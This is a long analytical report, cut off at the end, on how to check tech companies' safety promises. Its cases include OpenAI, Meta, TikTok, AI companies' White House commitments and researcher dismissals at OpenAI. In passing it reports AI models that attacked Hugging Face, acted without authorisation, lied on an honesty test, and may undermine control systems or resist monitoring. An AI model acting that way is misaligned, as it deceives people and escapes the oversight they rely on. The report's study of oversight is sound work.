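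Accounts differ on who decided not to call the police. Fortune (2026), relying on the Wall Street Journal, says the group of employees decided against it. Edelson's *Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, a law firm's campaign page, says the company's leadership refused and that some of the employees had wanted to call. Leaders declined a recommendation only if Edelson's account is right.

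OpenAI's rule was to report users to the police only when there was "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", and it said this account had not met that threshold. It also told the Globe and Mail that reporting people too often could distress a young person if officers turned up unannounced. That concern is reasonable, since most people who write about violence to a chatbot will never attack anyone.

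On 26 February OpenAI said it had since changed its rules and would now have alerted police to the Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols* reports that the company also promised Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, to use more flexible criteria for sharing account data with the authorities.

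These commitments are more specific than an expression of regret, but the first is weaker than it sounds. Anyone who writes a rule after an attack can make sure it would have caught the attacker. Suppose a company bans 10,000 accounts a year for violent content, and five belong to people who go on to hurt someone. A rule that reports every banned account would catch all five, but it would also give police the names of 9,995 other people. To judge OpenAI's new rule, Canadians would need to know how many other accounts it flags, and "more flexible" gives only the direction of the change, not its size.

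Solomon said he had not seen "a detailed plan for how these commitments will be implemented in practice", according to the BBC's *OpenAI vows safety policy changes after Tumbler Ridge shooting*. He wanted to know how OpenAI's reviewers made decisions, when they passed a case on and how they weighed users' privacy. He also raised the possibility of legislation if the company did not act quickly. OpenAI might have satisfied him by promising that a named executive would see every credible threat within 24 hours, that the company would publish quarterly counts of its reports to the police, and that an outside reviewer would examine a sample of the flagged accounts the company had not reported.

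In March, OpenAI confirmed to CTV News that it had agreed to help develop the federal "duty to report" standards sought by British Columbia's premier, David Eby. This could be its most important commitment, because a law can specify the date, who checks compliance and the penalty when a company leaves these out. But a company can help draft a law and still argue for a weak one.

Altman apologised to the town in a letter in April. He reaffirmed a commitment to "find ways to prevent tragedies like this in the future" and said OpenAI would keep working with all levels of government. Eby called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". The Next Web (2026) criticised the letter for making no specific policy commitments and for not acknowledging that employees had recommended reporting the account. The first criticism is a little harsh, since a letter to bereaved families is an odd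 place to set out thresholds for reporting accounts. The second is fairer, at least if leaders did overrule their staff.

### Altman's promise of employee-like access

Altman's promise of 12 September 2026 depended on a competitor's wording. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had proposed that every leading AI company give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of outside evaluators. They would verify that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to doing this whether or not others followed. Altman posted in reply that it was "a great idea, and we will do the same", with "more to share soon" (reproduced in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*).

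It was not clear how much Altman's promise of "the same" covered. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) explained that day that Anthropic's version gave evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they found. Ten days later, Constantin wrote that Altman had promised the desks and badges, though Altman's post mentions neither. This mistake is easy to make because readers tend to assume the most generous terms when a company promises to match somebody else, and the company can later choose narrower ones.

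On 22 September OpenAI said it would let outside groups assess its models during training, but it named no partner and set no terms for access. In October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, whom OpenAI had dismissed, used *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to ask the company to keep Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that it was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators, NPR reported.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* set out the terms for four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the systems that control them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. Goodfire will study models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

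*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions under which Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December with a handful of models, at least one of which OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI decides whether they get further access and may ask them to redact non-public information. They may not publish results about internal-only models. Transluce says this access is not comparable to "employee-like" access.

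Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, they must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI says evaluators can ask to speak to other people. Apollo's reports may include information from these conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

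Some limits on evaluators are easy to defend. Employees generally cannot publish what they learn at work, so an evaluator with an employee's access and a right to publish would put a company's secrets at greater risk than an employee does. OpenAI also points out that this kind of evaluation has no agreed standards yet. These are good reasons to review a report for trade secrets before publication, but weaker reasons to stop evaluators from reading ordinary messages between the people whose work they are assessing.

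The pilot is still an improvement on the arrangement in June, when OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's post about its evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). Transluce now has editorial control of its report, apart from the restrictions on redactions and internal-only models. It will disclose which access requests OpenAI refused and give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain publicly what limited its work.

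As of early December 2026, OpenAI has partly carried out the promise Altman made in September. He set no deadline, so OpenAI has not missed one. Transluce says both sides intend to do a broader assessment in early 2027 but have yet to settle the details. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but suspects that OpenAI is retreating from the promise, because it presented the pilot as fulfilling a different agreement, the White House Accord, without mentioning Altman's statement.

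### Scoring the statements

In the table, "yes" means a statement specifies a part clearly enough to check, and "partly" means it specifies the part in a way people could still argue about.

| Statement | Action | Owner | Date | Measure | Outside checker | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of computing power (2023) | Yes | No | Partly: four years, no schedule | Partly: 20%, but of what? | No | No |
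| More flexible police reporting (February 2026) | Partly | No | Partly: some changes already made | No | No | Partly: the minister raised legislation |
| Altman's letter to Tumbler Ridge (April 2026) | No | Yes: Altman | No | No | No | No |
| "We will do the same" (September 2026) | Partly | Partly: Altman, for OpenAI | No | Partly: an employee's access | Partly: the evaluators | No |
| Transluce pilot (November 2026) | Yes | Partly: a contact, then executives | Yes | Partly: "select" tests | Yes | Partly: complaint to the board's committee |

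Some parts of a promise depend on others, so ranking the promises by their row totals would be a mistake. An outside checker, for example, can do very little with a promise that has no measure. If a promise does have a measure, a leak can reveal that it wasn't kept even without a checker, as happened with the 20% promise. OpenAI did not set itself a penalty for breaking any of the five.

The pilot scores best, but it offers less than Altman promised in September. A company can always make a commitment more testable by making it smaller, so a more precise promise has to be compared with the one it replaces. Judging OpenAI only by whether it kept to the pilot's terms would miss the reduction.

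### Counting Meta's answers to 21 recommendations

A company that receives a long list of recommendations can also be vague by sorting its answers into categories with unclear boundaries. In 2022 the consultancy BSR reviewed how Meta's policies had affected people in Israel and Palestine during the violence of May 2021. Meta had commissioned the review after its Oversight Board, which hears appeals about what the company removes, recommended one. BSR made 21 recommendations. In *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta's Human Rights Impact*, Sissons (2022) wrote that Meta would implement ten, partly implement four, assess the feasibility of six and take no further action on one.

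Meta's success rate depends on what the ten answers in the middle are worth. If a partial commitment earns a credit of $a$ and a feasibility study earns $b$, each between 0 and 1, the rate is

$$\frac{10 + 4a + 6b}{21}.$$

| Way of counting | Rate |
|---|---|
| Full commitments only | 10 of 21 (48%) |
| Half credit for partial commitments | 12 of 21 (57%) |
| Full and partial commitments | 14 of 21 (67%) |
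| The same, leaving out the six under assessment | 14 of 15 (93%) |
| Everything Meta did not refuse | 20 of 21 (95%) |

A critic could therefore accurately say that Meta accepted fewer than half of the recommendations, while Meta could accurately say that it refused fewer than one in 20. The 93% figure is the most misleading, because it assumes that the six undecided recommendations would turn out like the others. Companies tend to accept the easy proposals first, so those still undecided are probably the hardest. Two-thirds is the fairest single figure for 2022, as long as it comes with a note that Meta had yet to decide on six recommendations.

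These were only promises, and Meta published updates on its progress in later years. Meta (2024) classed a recommendation as "Complete" once it had finished "full or partial implementation of our commitments". If Meta had agreed to half of a recommendation and then done half of that, it could have called the item complete with a quarter of BSR's proposal in place. Under that wording, it could also have marked one of its six feasibility studies complete after concluding that the idea was not feasible, though it may have put such cases in another category. Meta added that it would stop reporting on completed items. Meta (2025) used the same definition in the final update.

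In a joint letter that October, published in ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), civil society groups called Meta's response to some of the key recommendations "lackluster" and said the company was still removing too much Palestine-related content. The groups were campaigning for the changes, so their view is not neutral. But a percentage doesn't address their criticism, because counting recommendations gives a small change to a procedure the same weight as a change that affects millions of posts.

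Meta deserves credit for publishing the list and returning to it for three years. It never publicly answered most of the recommendations from its own staff.

### Why a careful company may avoid precision

Meta's full response included a disclaimer that the steps it was taking "should not be construed as an admission, agreement with, or acceptance of any findings". Meta probably wanted to avoid creating evidence that could be used against it. If a company accepts that its product causes a harm, promises a remedy by June and misses the date, someone harmed in July can use the promise to show that the company knew about the danger.

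Public statements can create other legal risks. On 18 September 2026, six days after Altman's post, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. The complaint contains no internal documents and relies almost entirely on executives' public statements, according to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the response to it as acceptance. Amodei had written that some safety discussions between companies would need an antitrust waiver, and the plaintiffs use even that as evidence that the companies knew the risk.

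Vagueness is poor protection against the kind of claim made in the complaint, though a lawyer who read it might well advise executives to say less. "We will do the same" sounds more like an agreement between rivals than a detailed plan for OpenAI's own evaluators would have sounded, and a promise to report threats to the police or publish a survey doesn't involve a rival.

Uncertainty is a better excuse. A company that makes 14 specific promises, as many as Meta made in full or in part, and has a 90% chance of keeping each one independently, has only a

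$$0.9^{14} \approx 23\%$$

chance of keeping them all. If the press treats one missed promise as proof of bad faith, a careful company will make fewer promises or blur them. Research makes this worse, because nobody can honestly promise that an untested safety measure will work by a certain date. A company can still promise when it will decide. "We will finish the feasibility study by 1 March and publish the result" commits Meta to nothing it cannot control, and it would have made the six undecided answers checkable.

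Competition can also make a company reluctant to commit itself. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, warned of "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. A company that promises to delay its next model by three months gives its rivals three extra months and advance notice of the delay. But it could make the promise conditional, for example by promising to wait three months if two named competitors publish the same promise by a certain date. The company would lose nothing if they refused, and everyone would know what it had to do if they agreed.

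## Checking whether a promised change was made and worked

A company's claim that it has kept a promise needs three checks: whether it released the change, whether people use it, and whether it reduces the harm. A company can pass the first check and fail the others. Meta, for example, released a setting that hid like counts on Instagram, but 0.72% of users switched it on.

If a change reaches a share $u$ of the people at risk, and cuts the harm they suffer by a fraction $e$ on average, then it cuts the total harm by about

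$$u \times e,$$

assuming that the people it reaches were suffering as much as everyone else. A setting that halves bullying for the 2% of teenagers who turn it on reduces bullying by 1%. So does a default that reaches every teenager and prevents one incident in 100. The remedies differ, because the setting needs more users and the default needs a better design.

Anyone with a phone can check whether a feature exists. Usually only the company knows how many people use it, and the company is also best placed to run the experiment or repeated survey needed to measure the feature's effect. Most of what the public knows about use and effect has therefore come out through lawsuits.

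### TikTok's 60-minute limit

In March 2023 the video app TikTok announced a default limit of 60 minutes a day for teenagers. Fortune (2023) reported that teenagers could opt out, but TikTok would then prompt them to set their own limit.

TikTok ran an experiment on the limit, and the result became public in October 2024, when Kentucky sued the company and accidentally revealed the redacted parts of its complaint. According to ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, the prompts reduced teenagers' average use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107. That is a fall of 1.4%, and it left the average 47 minutes above the limit. If the teenagers who obeyed the limit would otherwise have been average users, each of them gave up 48.5 minutes, so only

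$$\frac{1.5}{48.5} \approx 3\%$$

of teenagers can have obeyed it. Perhaps many of them stopped a minute or two early instead, but the result rules out most heavy users keeping to an hour.

According to the complaint, TikTok judged the feature by three measures, which included "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage" but not reduced screen time. "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent," a project manager wrote, in a document quoted by Boise State Public Radio (2024). An executive, Zhu Wenjia, allegedly approved the limit only if it had a minimal effect on TikTok's "core metrics", and the company planned to "revisit the design" if teenagers' use fell by more than 10%. A 10% fall would have reduced average use to about 98 minutes, less than a quarter of the way to the limit.

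TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, said the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes" and takes outdated documents out of context, and pointed out that TikTok had introduced the limit voluntarily. The plan to revisit the design may have been innocent, since any company would want to know why a feature had reduced use by a tenth. A reminder may also help the few people who want to stop, even if average use barely changes. But TikTok knew that the effect was tiny, and Kentucky alleges that it did not try to improve the tool.

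In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), the European Commission concluded that TikTok's screen-time tools do not seem effective because they are "easy to dismiss". Euronews (2026) reported that this criticism covered the automatic one-hour limit. Lexology Pro's *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings* (2026) reported that TikTok called the findings "categorically false". The Commission also faulted TikTok for disregarding how long minors use the app at night and how often people open it. Night-time use and frequency of opening are better signs of compulsive use than average minutes, because a teenager may use the app for 90 seconds less in the afternoon and still be scrolling at 2 a.m.

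### How few teenagers used Instagram's break reminder

TikTok's limit applied to teenagers by default and changed little. Instagram's Take a Break reminder was optional, and hardly anyone turned it on. Mosseri announced it in a blog post in December 2021, the day before he testified to Congress, and wrote that over 90% of teenagers who set the reminders kept them on. The post left out how many people had turned them on. Those figures came out in the 2026 Oakland trial and appear in SBS's *Meta touted its teen safety tool*, MLex (2026) and The Next Web's *Meta refused to switch a teen safety tool on by default*.

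| Share of teenagers | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Over 90% | Kept the reminder on, out of those who had turned it on | SBS |
| 33% | Knew that Take a Break existed | MLex |
| 1.8% | Adopted it | SBS |
| Under 0.165% | Switched it on and then took the break | The Next Web |

Mosseri admitted that Meta had not disclosed the low adoption. The published figure was still true. Meta's lawyer, Brian Stekloff, asked Volichenko, the states' own witness, whether it had been a sham, and Volichenko answered, "No, it was accurate." He thought the team had reached its goal but that the goal was not ambitious enough. A parent reading the post would still probably have thought the tool was popular.

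Mosseri testified that "most teens didn't want" the reminder, according to The Jerusalem Post. The figures give this some support if they describe the same period, since only about one in 18 of the teenagers who knew about the reminder had adopted it. But two-thirds of teenagers did not know about it, partly because of Meta's own choices. An internal document said the company was selective about which users it notified and left long gaps between notifications "to minimize ecosystem impact". Another, from 2023, called the opt-in strategy "ineffective" at reducing problematic use. Quiet Mode, an optional setting that silences notifications at night, had a higher adoption rate of 8.7%.

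Stekloff pointed out that even a tiny percentage of Instagram's teenagers is hundreds of thousands of people, and Volichenko agreed. The lawyer's stronger point was that a teenager who opens the app dozens of times a day, for a few minutes each time, may have a serious problem but never scroll long enough to trigger the reminder, so getting everyone to use the tool would not have helped that teenager.

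Mosseri told the jury that use has improved significantly since then. The reminder is now on by default, and Meta said in 2025 that 97% of users aged 13 to 15 keep the default restrictions. This has the same weakness as the 90% figure, because it counts people who leave a setting alone. Under-16s also need a parent's consent to change the setting, but anyone can snooze the reminder. To show that the reminder works, Meta would have to publish how many teenagers close the app when they see it and how long they stay off.

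### Outside tests of the tools

In 2025 Béjar and Cybersecurity for Democracy, a research group at New York University and Northeastern University, tested whether Instagram's safety features did what Meta had announced. They published the results with several child-safety groups in Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025).

The researchers started with 53 items on Meta's own list of tools for teenagers and parents. They left out four that were not mainly about safety and two for methodological reasons, and tested the other 47. They set up accounts for teenagers with the default settings, for supervising parents, and for adults and teenagers trying to contact or harass someone. They acted out a scenario for each feature with these accounts and recorded the screen. Béjar did a first round in March, and the researchers repeated the tests in June and July.

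| Rating | Meaning | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Red | No longer available, or easy to get round in under three minutes | 30 (64%) |
| Yellow | Worked, but with a serious limitation | 9 (19%) |
| Green | Worked as described | 8 (17%) |

The controls on sensitive content did worst, with all eight rated red. Meta had announced that it was blocking the hashtag "#edrecovery", for example, but when a tester typed only part of it, Instagram suggested alternatives that led to similar material about eating disorders. Parents could not tell from their own accounts that Instagram had recommended violent or self-harm content to their children.

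The rubric is strict, because a feature that reduced harm without preventing it could get no better than yellow, however large the reduction. A block that a determined teenager can get round in three minutes may still protect one who isn't trying to. The list consisted of press releases, some of which described changes to older tools, so the 64% is a share of announcements and doesn't measure how much protection teenagers have. Fairplay campaigns for tougher laws on social media, but the report acknowledges the main limit of the method, which is that scenario tests cannot show how often teenagers come to harm.

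Meta called the report "misleading, dangerously speculative", according to The Independent's *Instagram's 'deliberate design choices' make it unsafe for teens despite Meta promises*. It objected, for instance, that the testers had faulted its offensive-word filter for missing abuse in ordinary messages, when Meta had designed the filter only for message requests. It also said that teenagers with the new protections saw less sensitive content, had less unwanted contact and spent less time on Instagram at night. Antigone Davis, Meta's head of safety, told RTÉ that the company's research supported this. These are the right outcomes to measure, and they could all have improved even if many individual tools were broken. But Meta gave no numbers in its statement and did not say which groups of teenagers it had compared.

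People can disagree about whether a feature even exists. Fairplay classed Take a Break as apparently discontinued because the testers found no way to turn it on and were never prompted to. Meta told the Oakland court that teenagers had been given the feature by default since September 2024. Meta may now use the name for the reminder that appears after an hour, which Fairplay did find.

In June 2026 researchers from the same two universities published a broader audit, covering Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. They checked whether each safety feature worked as described and whether a child could realistically use it, according to the Social Science Research Council's *Broken, Buried, or Missing*. Of 86 features, 51 failed. The failure rate was 50% on TikTok, 66% on Instagram and 73% on Snapchat, according to Duffy's *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working*.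 Meta replied that some "missing" features may have had nothing to react to. That objection is fair for the warning screens that testers didn't see on sensitive posts, since Instagram may not have shown them any such posts.

Reporters later repeated many of the tests. According to *Many child safety features on social apps don’t work, report finds* (2026), a New York Times article carried by The Star, adults could still find and contact teenagers on Snapchat almost a month after the researchers had told the company about the problem. By then, TikTok had stopped suggesting searches such as "how to pretend to eat your food", but it still filled a test account's page with images promoting extreme thinness.

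Meta and YouTube also answered that children cannot dismiss a time limit set by a parent, and the audit had left parental controls out. These limits depend on parents setting them, and Mosseri could not recall Meta ever disclosing what share of teen accounts have parental controls turned on. Project MYST, a study by Meta and the University of Chicago, also found that parental supervision had little effect on teenagers' compulsive use, according to The Mainstream's *Meta internal study indicates parental supervision may not reduce teen social media* (2026). Unless the study assigned supervision at random, it could have missed a real benefit, because parents are more likely to step in when a child already has a problem. Even so, the finding raises doubts about the approach of the four largest platforms, which have been moving from protective defaults towards tools such as parental controls,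 according to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026).

### Changes that came closest to passing

Facebook's 2020 change to the ranking of civic and health posts has the strongest case for passing all three checks. The company made the change, users did not have to switch anything on, and it reduced the spread of false material in early tests. But the evidence of benefit comes from leaked documents and predates the full release.

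The best recent example that outsiders have tested is Instagram's 2021 block on messages from adults whom a teenager does not follow. When Béjar tried it with test accounts in March 2025, the message went through. Meta appears to have fixed this afterwards, and the 2026 audit found that the block worked. The block is automatic, so it does not depend on users turning it on. The auditors also gave a passing grade to Instagram's private-by-default accounts for minors, which Meta's researchers had recommended in 2019.

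A gap in the block lets an adult reply freely to a teenager who messages first, even if the teenager does not follow the adult. Meta says this is intended, because the teenager has shown that they want to talk. That is reasonable when the adult is a football coach, but Fairplay found Instagram encouraging teenagers to follow adults they did not know.

Nobody outside Meta can say how many unwanted advances the block has prevented. Meta could estimate this by repeating Béjar's survey and comparing the answers with those from 2021. But Instagram has changed in other ways since then, so it would be hard to attribute any improvement to the block alone. A better method would have been to introduce the block for a random half of teenagers a few weeks before the rest.

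### Scoring AI companies on their White House commitments

Outsiders checking on AI developers have mostly had to rely on what the companies publish. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, including promises to test models for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft and report their limitations. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined how far the 16 companies had kept these commitments.

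Researchers split the companies' commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company shares information about risks with the government. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on every indicator, using only documents the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (75.6%), and the whole team settled the rest. The companies' average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators (83.3%), and Apple scored lowest, meeting four (13.3%).

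Only Google and Inflection earned the point on the indicator for whether a company empowers its trust and safety teams. Both had described safety assessments before launch and teams with the authority to act against malicious users. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft did not earn the point.

A zero means that the scorers found no sufficient evidence, which is different from finding that a company had done nothing. Suppose a company carries out a share $d$ of its promises and publishes proof of a share $q$ of what it has done. Its score is then

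$$d \times q.$$

A company that kept all its commitments but documented only half of them would score 50%, the same as a company that kept only half and documented those. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly. The commitment to secure model weights, the files that contain a trained model, had the lowest average score. Secrecy is also easiest to defend for that commitment, because a detailed account of the defences could help a thief.

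That average also shows how much one judgement can matter. The paper's summary gives 17%, while its results give 22.9%. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which gets full marks in the table of scores but is listed in the summary among the companies with zero.

Scores can also be too generous. Companies that made no audio or image models automatically passed all four indicators on labelling AI-generated sound and pictures, which gave them as many points as Apple earned in total. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partnered with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. The study mostly checks whether companies released the measures they promised. A high score doesn't show that a commitment made anyone safer, or that the company would have behaved differently without it.

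In March 2025, a few months after the study's cut-off date, Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report it had promised for such models. A spokesperson told Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". If so, Google had kept its promise to test the model but was late in publishing the report, although outsiders could confirm only that the report was late.

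### The Midas Project's record of changed and broken policies

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, tracks AI companies' safety policies on a dashboard called Watchtower. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher sorts the group's findings into rules that companies evaded, ignored or changed.

The clearest breach is by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. In August 2025 it published a policy under which it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. The company argued that the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. xAI could have included that exception, which might be defensible, when it wrote the policy. Its later model Grok 4.1 Thinking lied 49% of the time. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance alone could move such a score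 by about three points either way, so 49% would be weak evidence that the true rate was below the limit.

The case against Google is more circumstantial. Its policy calls for new evaluations when an update brings a "material increase in performance". After an update in February 2026, Gemini 3's Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then said it had also run additional ones. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had already been running on the new model. Google may have run the tests its policy required, but it had not published results for the system people were using that week.

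Gallagher's other cases include OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex under a disputed reading of its rules, and Anthropic's decision to drop a promise to pause development. The Midas Project looks for failures, so its record cannot show what share of promises companies keep. It also catches broken promises more easily when they were precise than when they were vague.

Tracking changes to promises matters because a company can rewrite one and then pass any check against the new version. Wang and colleagues praise a page where Anthropic lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done about each. Other companies could publish a similar page, along with dated copies of every policy they have replaced and the reason for each change.

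## What researchers can do after a refusal

Staff who make a safety proposal usually know before any watchdog that the company has rejected or quietly dropped it. They can record their objection, appeal to a committee or the board, organise with colleagues, talk to an outside evaluator, report to a regulator or resign in public. The risk to their careers rises roughly in that order, though the law protects some reports to regulators and almost no conversations with evaluators.

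### Written objections and internal appeals

A written objection rarely reverses a decision. Margaret Stewart told Mark Zuckerberg that he was wrong about cosmetic-surgery filters, and Instagram still allowed them. But because she and Uber's Robbie Miller put their warnings in writing, executives at both companies could not later say that nobody had raised the danger.

An objection is more useful inside the company if it includes a checkable prediction. A researcher might write that a launch has a 10% chance of causing a particular harm within a year, and say what evidence would change her mind. If she gives the same estimate for 20 launches and two cause the predicted harm, her judgement was sound. Executives may remember 18 false alarms, but her recorded estimates let them distinguish her from a colleague who objects to everything.

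Writing a memo about the refusal carries little risk, but opposing lawyers can obtain such memos in a lawsuit, so a company's own lawyers may discourage people from writing them. An employee who keeps copies at home for protection may also break a confidentiality rule, which gives the employer a legitimate reason to dismiss them.

A researcher can appeal to someone who may have less at stake in the launch. At OpenAI, that could be the Safety Advisory Group, which reviews risks internally, or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The researcher may lose the goodwill of the manager who said no, and the appeal is unlikely to help if the person with the final say has the same incentives as that manager. At Meta, that person is Mark Zuckerberg, who controls most of the shareholder votes and made several of the disputed decisions himself.

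Internal objections sometimes succeed. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because of concerns its researchers had raised. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent in completing tasks, which OpenAI had to weigh against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI was unusually receptive to the researchers' concerns because its models had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier.

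### Acting with colleagues

Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that 1,134 employees of AI companies had signed the *Pacing the Frontier* petition of July 2026. More people signed afterwards. Korbak and colleagues put the number of signatories from OpenAI at 394.

Signatories are safer in a large group than in a small one. If a company is willing to dismiss ten of them and picks them at random, each faces a 50% risk in a group of 20 and about a 2.5% risk in a group of 394. The first people to sign face the most danger, which organisers can reduce by making signatures take effect only after a set number of people, say 200, have signed.

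This petition was also safe to sign because it demanded nothing of the signatories' employers. The signatories asked the US government to "support an international effort" to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI research. Engineers who signed were hardly dissenting, since some company leaders signed too. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, and several of its other founders, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen.

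People who disagree about how fast AI should advance can agree that the world needs a way to slow it down. A petition asking OpenAI to answer, within 30 days, its two employees' request for better monitoring would have attracted fewer signatures, but everyone would have known whether it had worked. It would also have been riskier to sign. US labour law protects employees who act together to improve their working conditions, but it excludes most managers, and a court might not regard the monitoring of AI models as a working condition.

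Researchers have some bargaining power before they join a company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and says that once a few have done so, those companies "almost without fail" become more interested in the practice. His account is plausible because the industry competes fiercely for a small number of people, though he is a chief executive giving a flattering description of his own strategy. A candidate with two offers could ask each company to explain in writing what happens when it refuses a safety recommendation.

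### Outside evaluators and the dismissals at OpenAI

An outside evaluator can confirm a researcher's concern and may be able to publish it. But explaining the concern usually means sharing confidential information, which is risky for the researcher. Three people at OpenAI lost their jobs in a dispute over such information, though they do not mention any refused recommendation in their letter about it.

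Tomek Korbak studied whether people can monitor AI models by reading their "chain of thought", the reasoning a model writes before it answers. He was also METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mikita Balesni tested models for misalignment and helped with the same investigation. Jasmine Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

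The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October it added that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). OpenAI told NPR that each had broken the rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. The company has not publicly described any specific violation.

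The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says the company accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. He had been working on an agreement between companies to keep their models easy to monitor, and says senior people at OpenAI knew and approved. Wang says OpenAI's reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. She says she had been given access for recruiting, had asked IT to remove it, and opened a sensitive message by accident, which she reported to the executive within minutes. All three deny leaking information for an article about how hard OpenAI's Astra model was to monitor.

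The two accounts overlap more than the argument suggests. Wang agrees that she opened the email, and Korbak and Balesni agree that they talked to outsiders a great deal. They disagree with OpenAI about what its rules allowed. According to the letter, OpenAI was still writing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation while the work went on. If so, the company may struggle to point to a clear policy that Korbak broke. But an employee with permission to talk to an evaluator can still share something the permission did not cover.

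Employers often keep the reasons for a dismissal private to protect the person's privacy or avoid a lawsuit. That does not explain why OpenAI would withhold the details from the researchers themselves, and Balesni publicly invited OpenAI to write to them. OpenAI could let a neutral reviewer see the policies and their dates, and check how it had treated people who broke the same rules for reasons unrelated to safety. If OpenAI had only warned those people, its explanation would look much weaker.

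Even if OpenAI was right about all three, the way it acted may discourage others. The researchers wrote that "everyone at OpenAI is left guessing where the line is", and people who are unsure what is allowed tend to be very cautious.

They ended their letter with three recommendations. An unnamed research leader replied in an internal memo, which OpenAI shared with NPR, that the company "strongly" agreed with them. What it has done since varies:

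- **Keep the promise to embed outside evaluators.** Six weeks after the dismissals became public, OpenAI announced its pilot with METR and three other organisations. The researchers had feared that it would stop working with METR, and it did not. They had also feared narrower access, and the pilot's terms do fall short of what Altman promised in September.
- **Keep advanced models monitorable.** The researchers wanted OpenAI to hold back from developments that make monitoring harder for as long as it relies on monitoring for safety. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the first shared limit on AI's abilities should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. No such limit exists yet, so this does not prevent OpenAI from training a less monitorable model.
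- **Protect open discussion with outside safety researchers, and publish clear rules for it.** "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns," the memo's author wrote. The pilot does contain a clear rule on when employees may talk to Apollo Research's team, but it allows less than the close, informal contact that the letter defended.

*OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 20 House Democrats wrote to Altman at the end of October, asking him to protect whistleblowers at OpenAI. In the letter, which had no legal force, they also asked him to keep the company's pause on its models in place until independent oversight existed.

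### Reporting to a regulator

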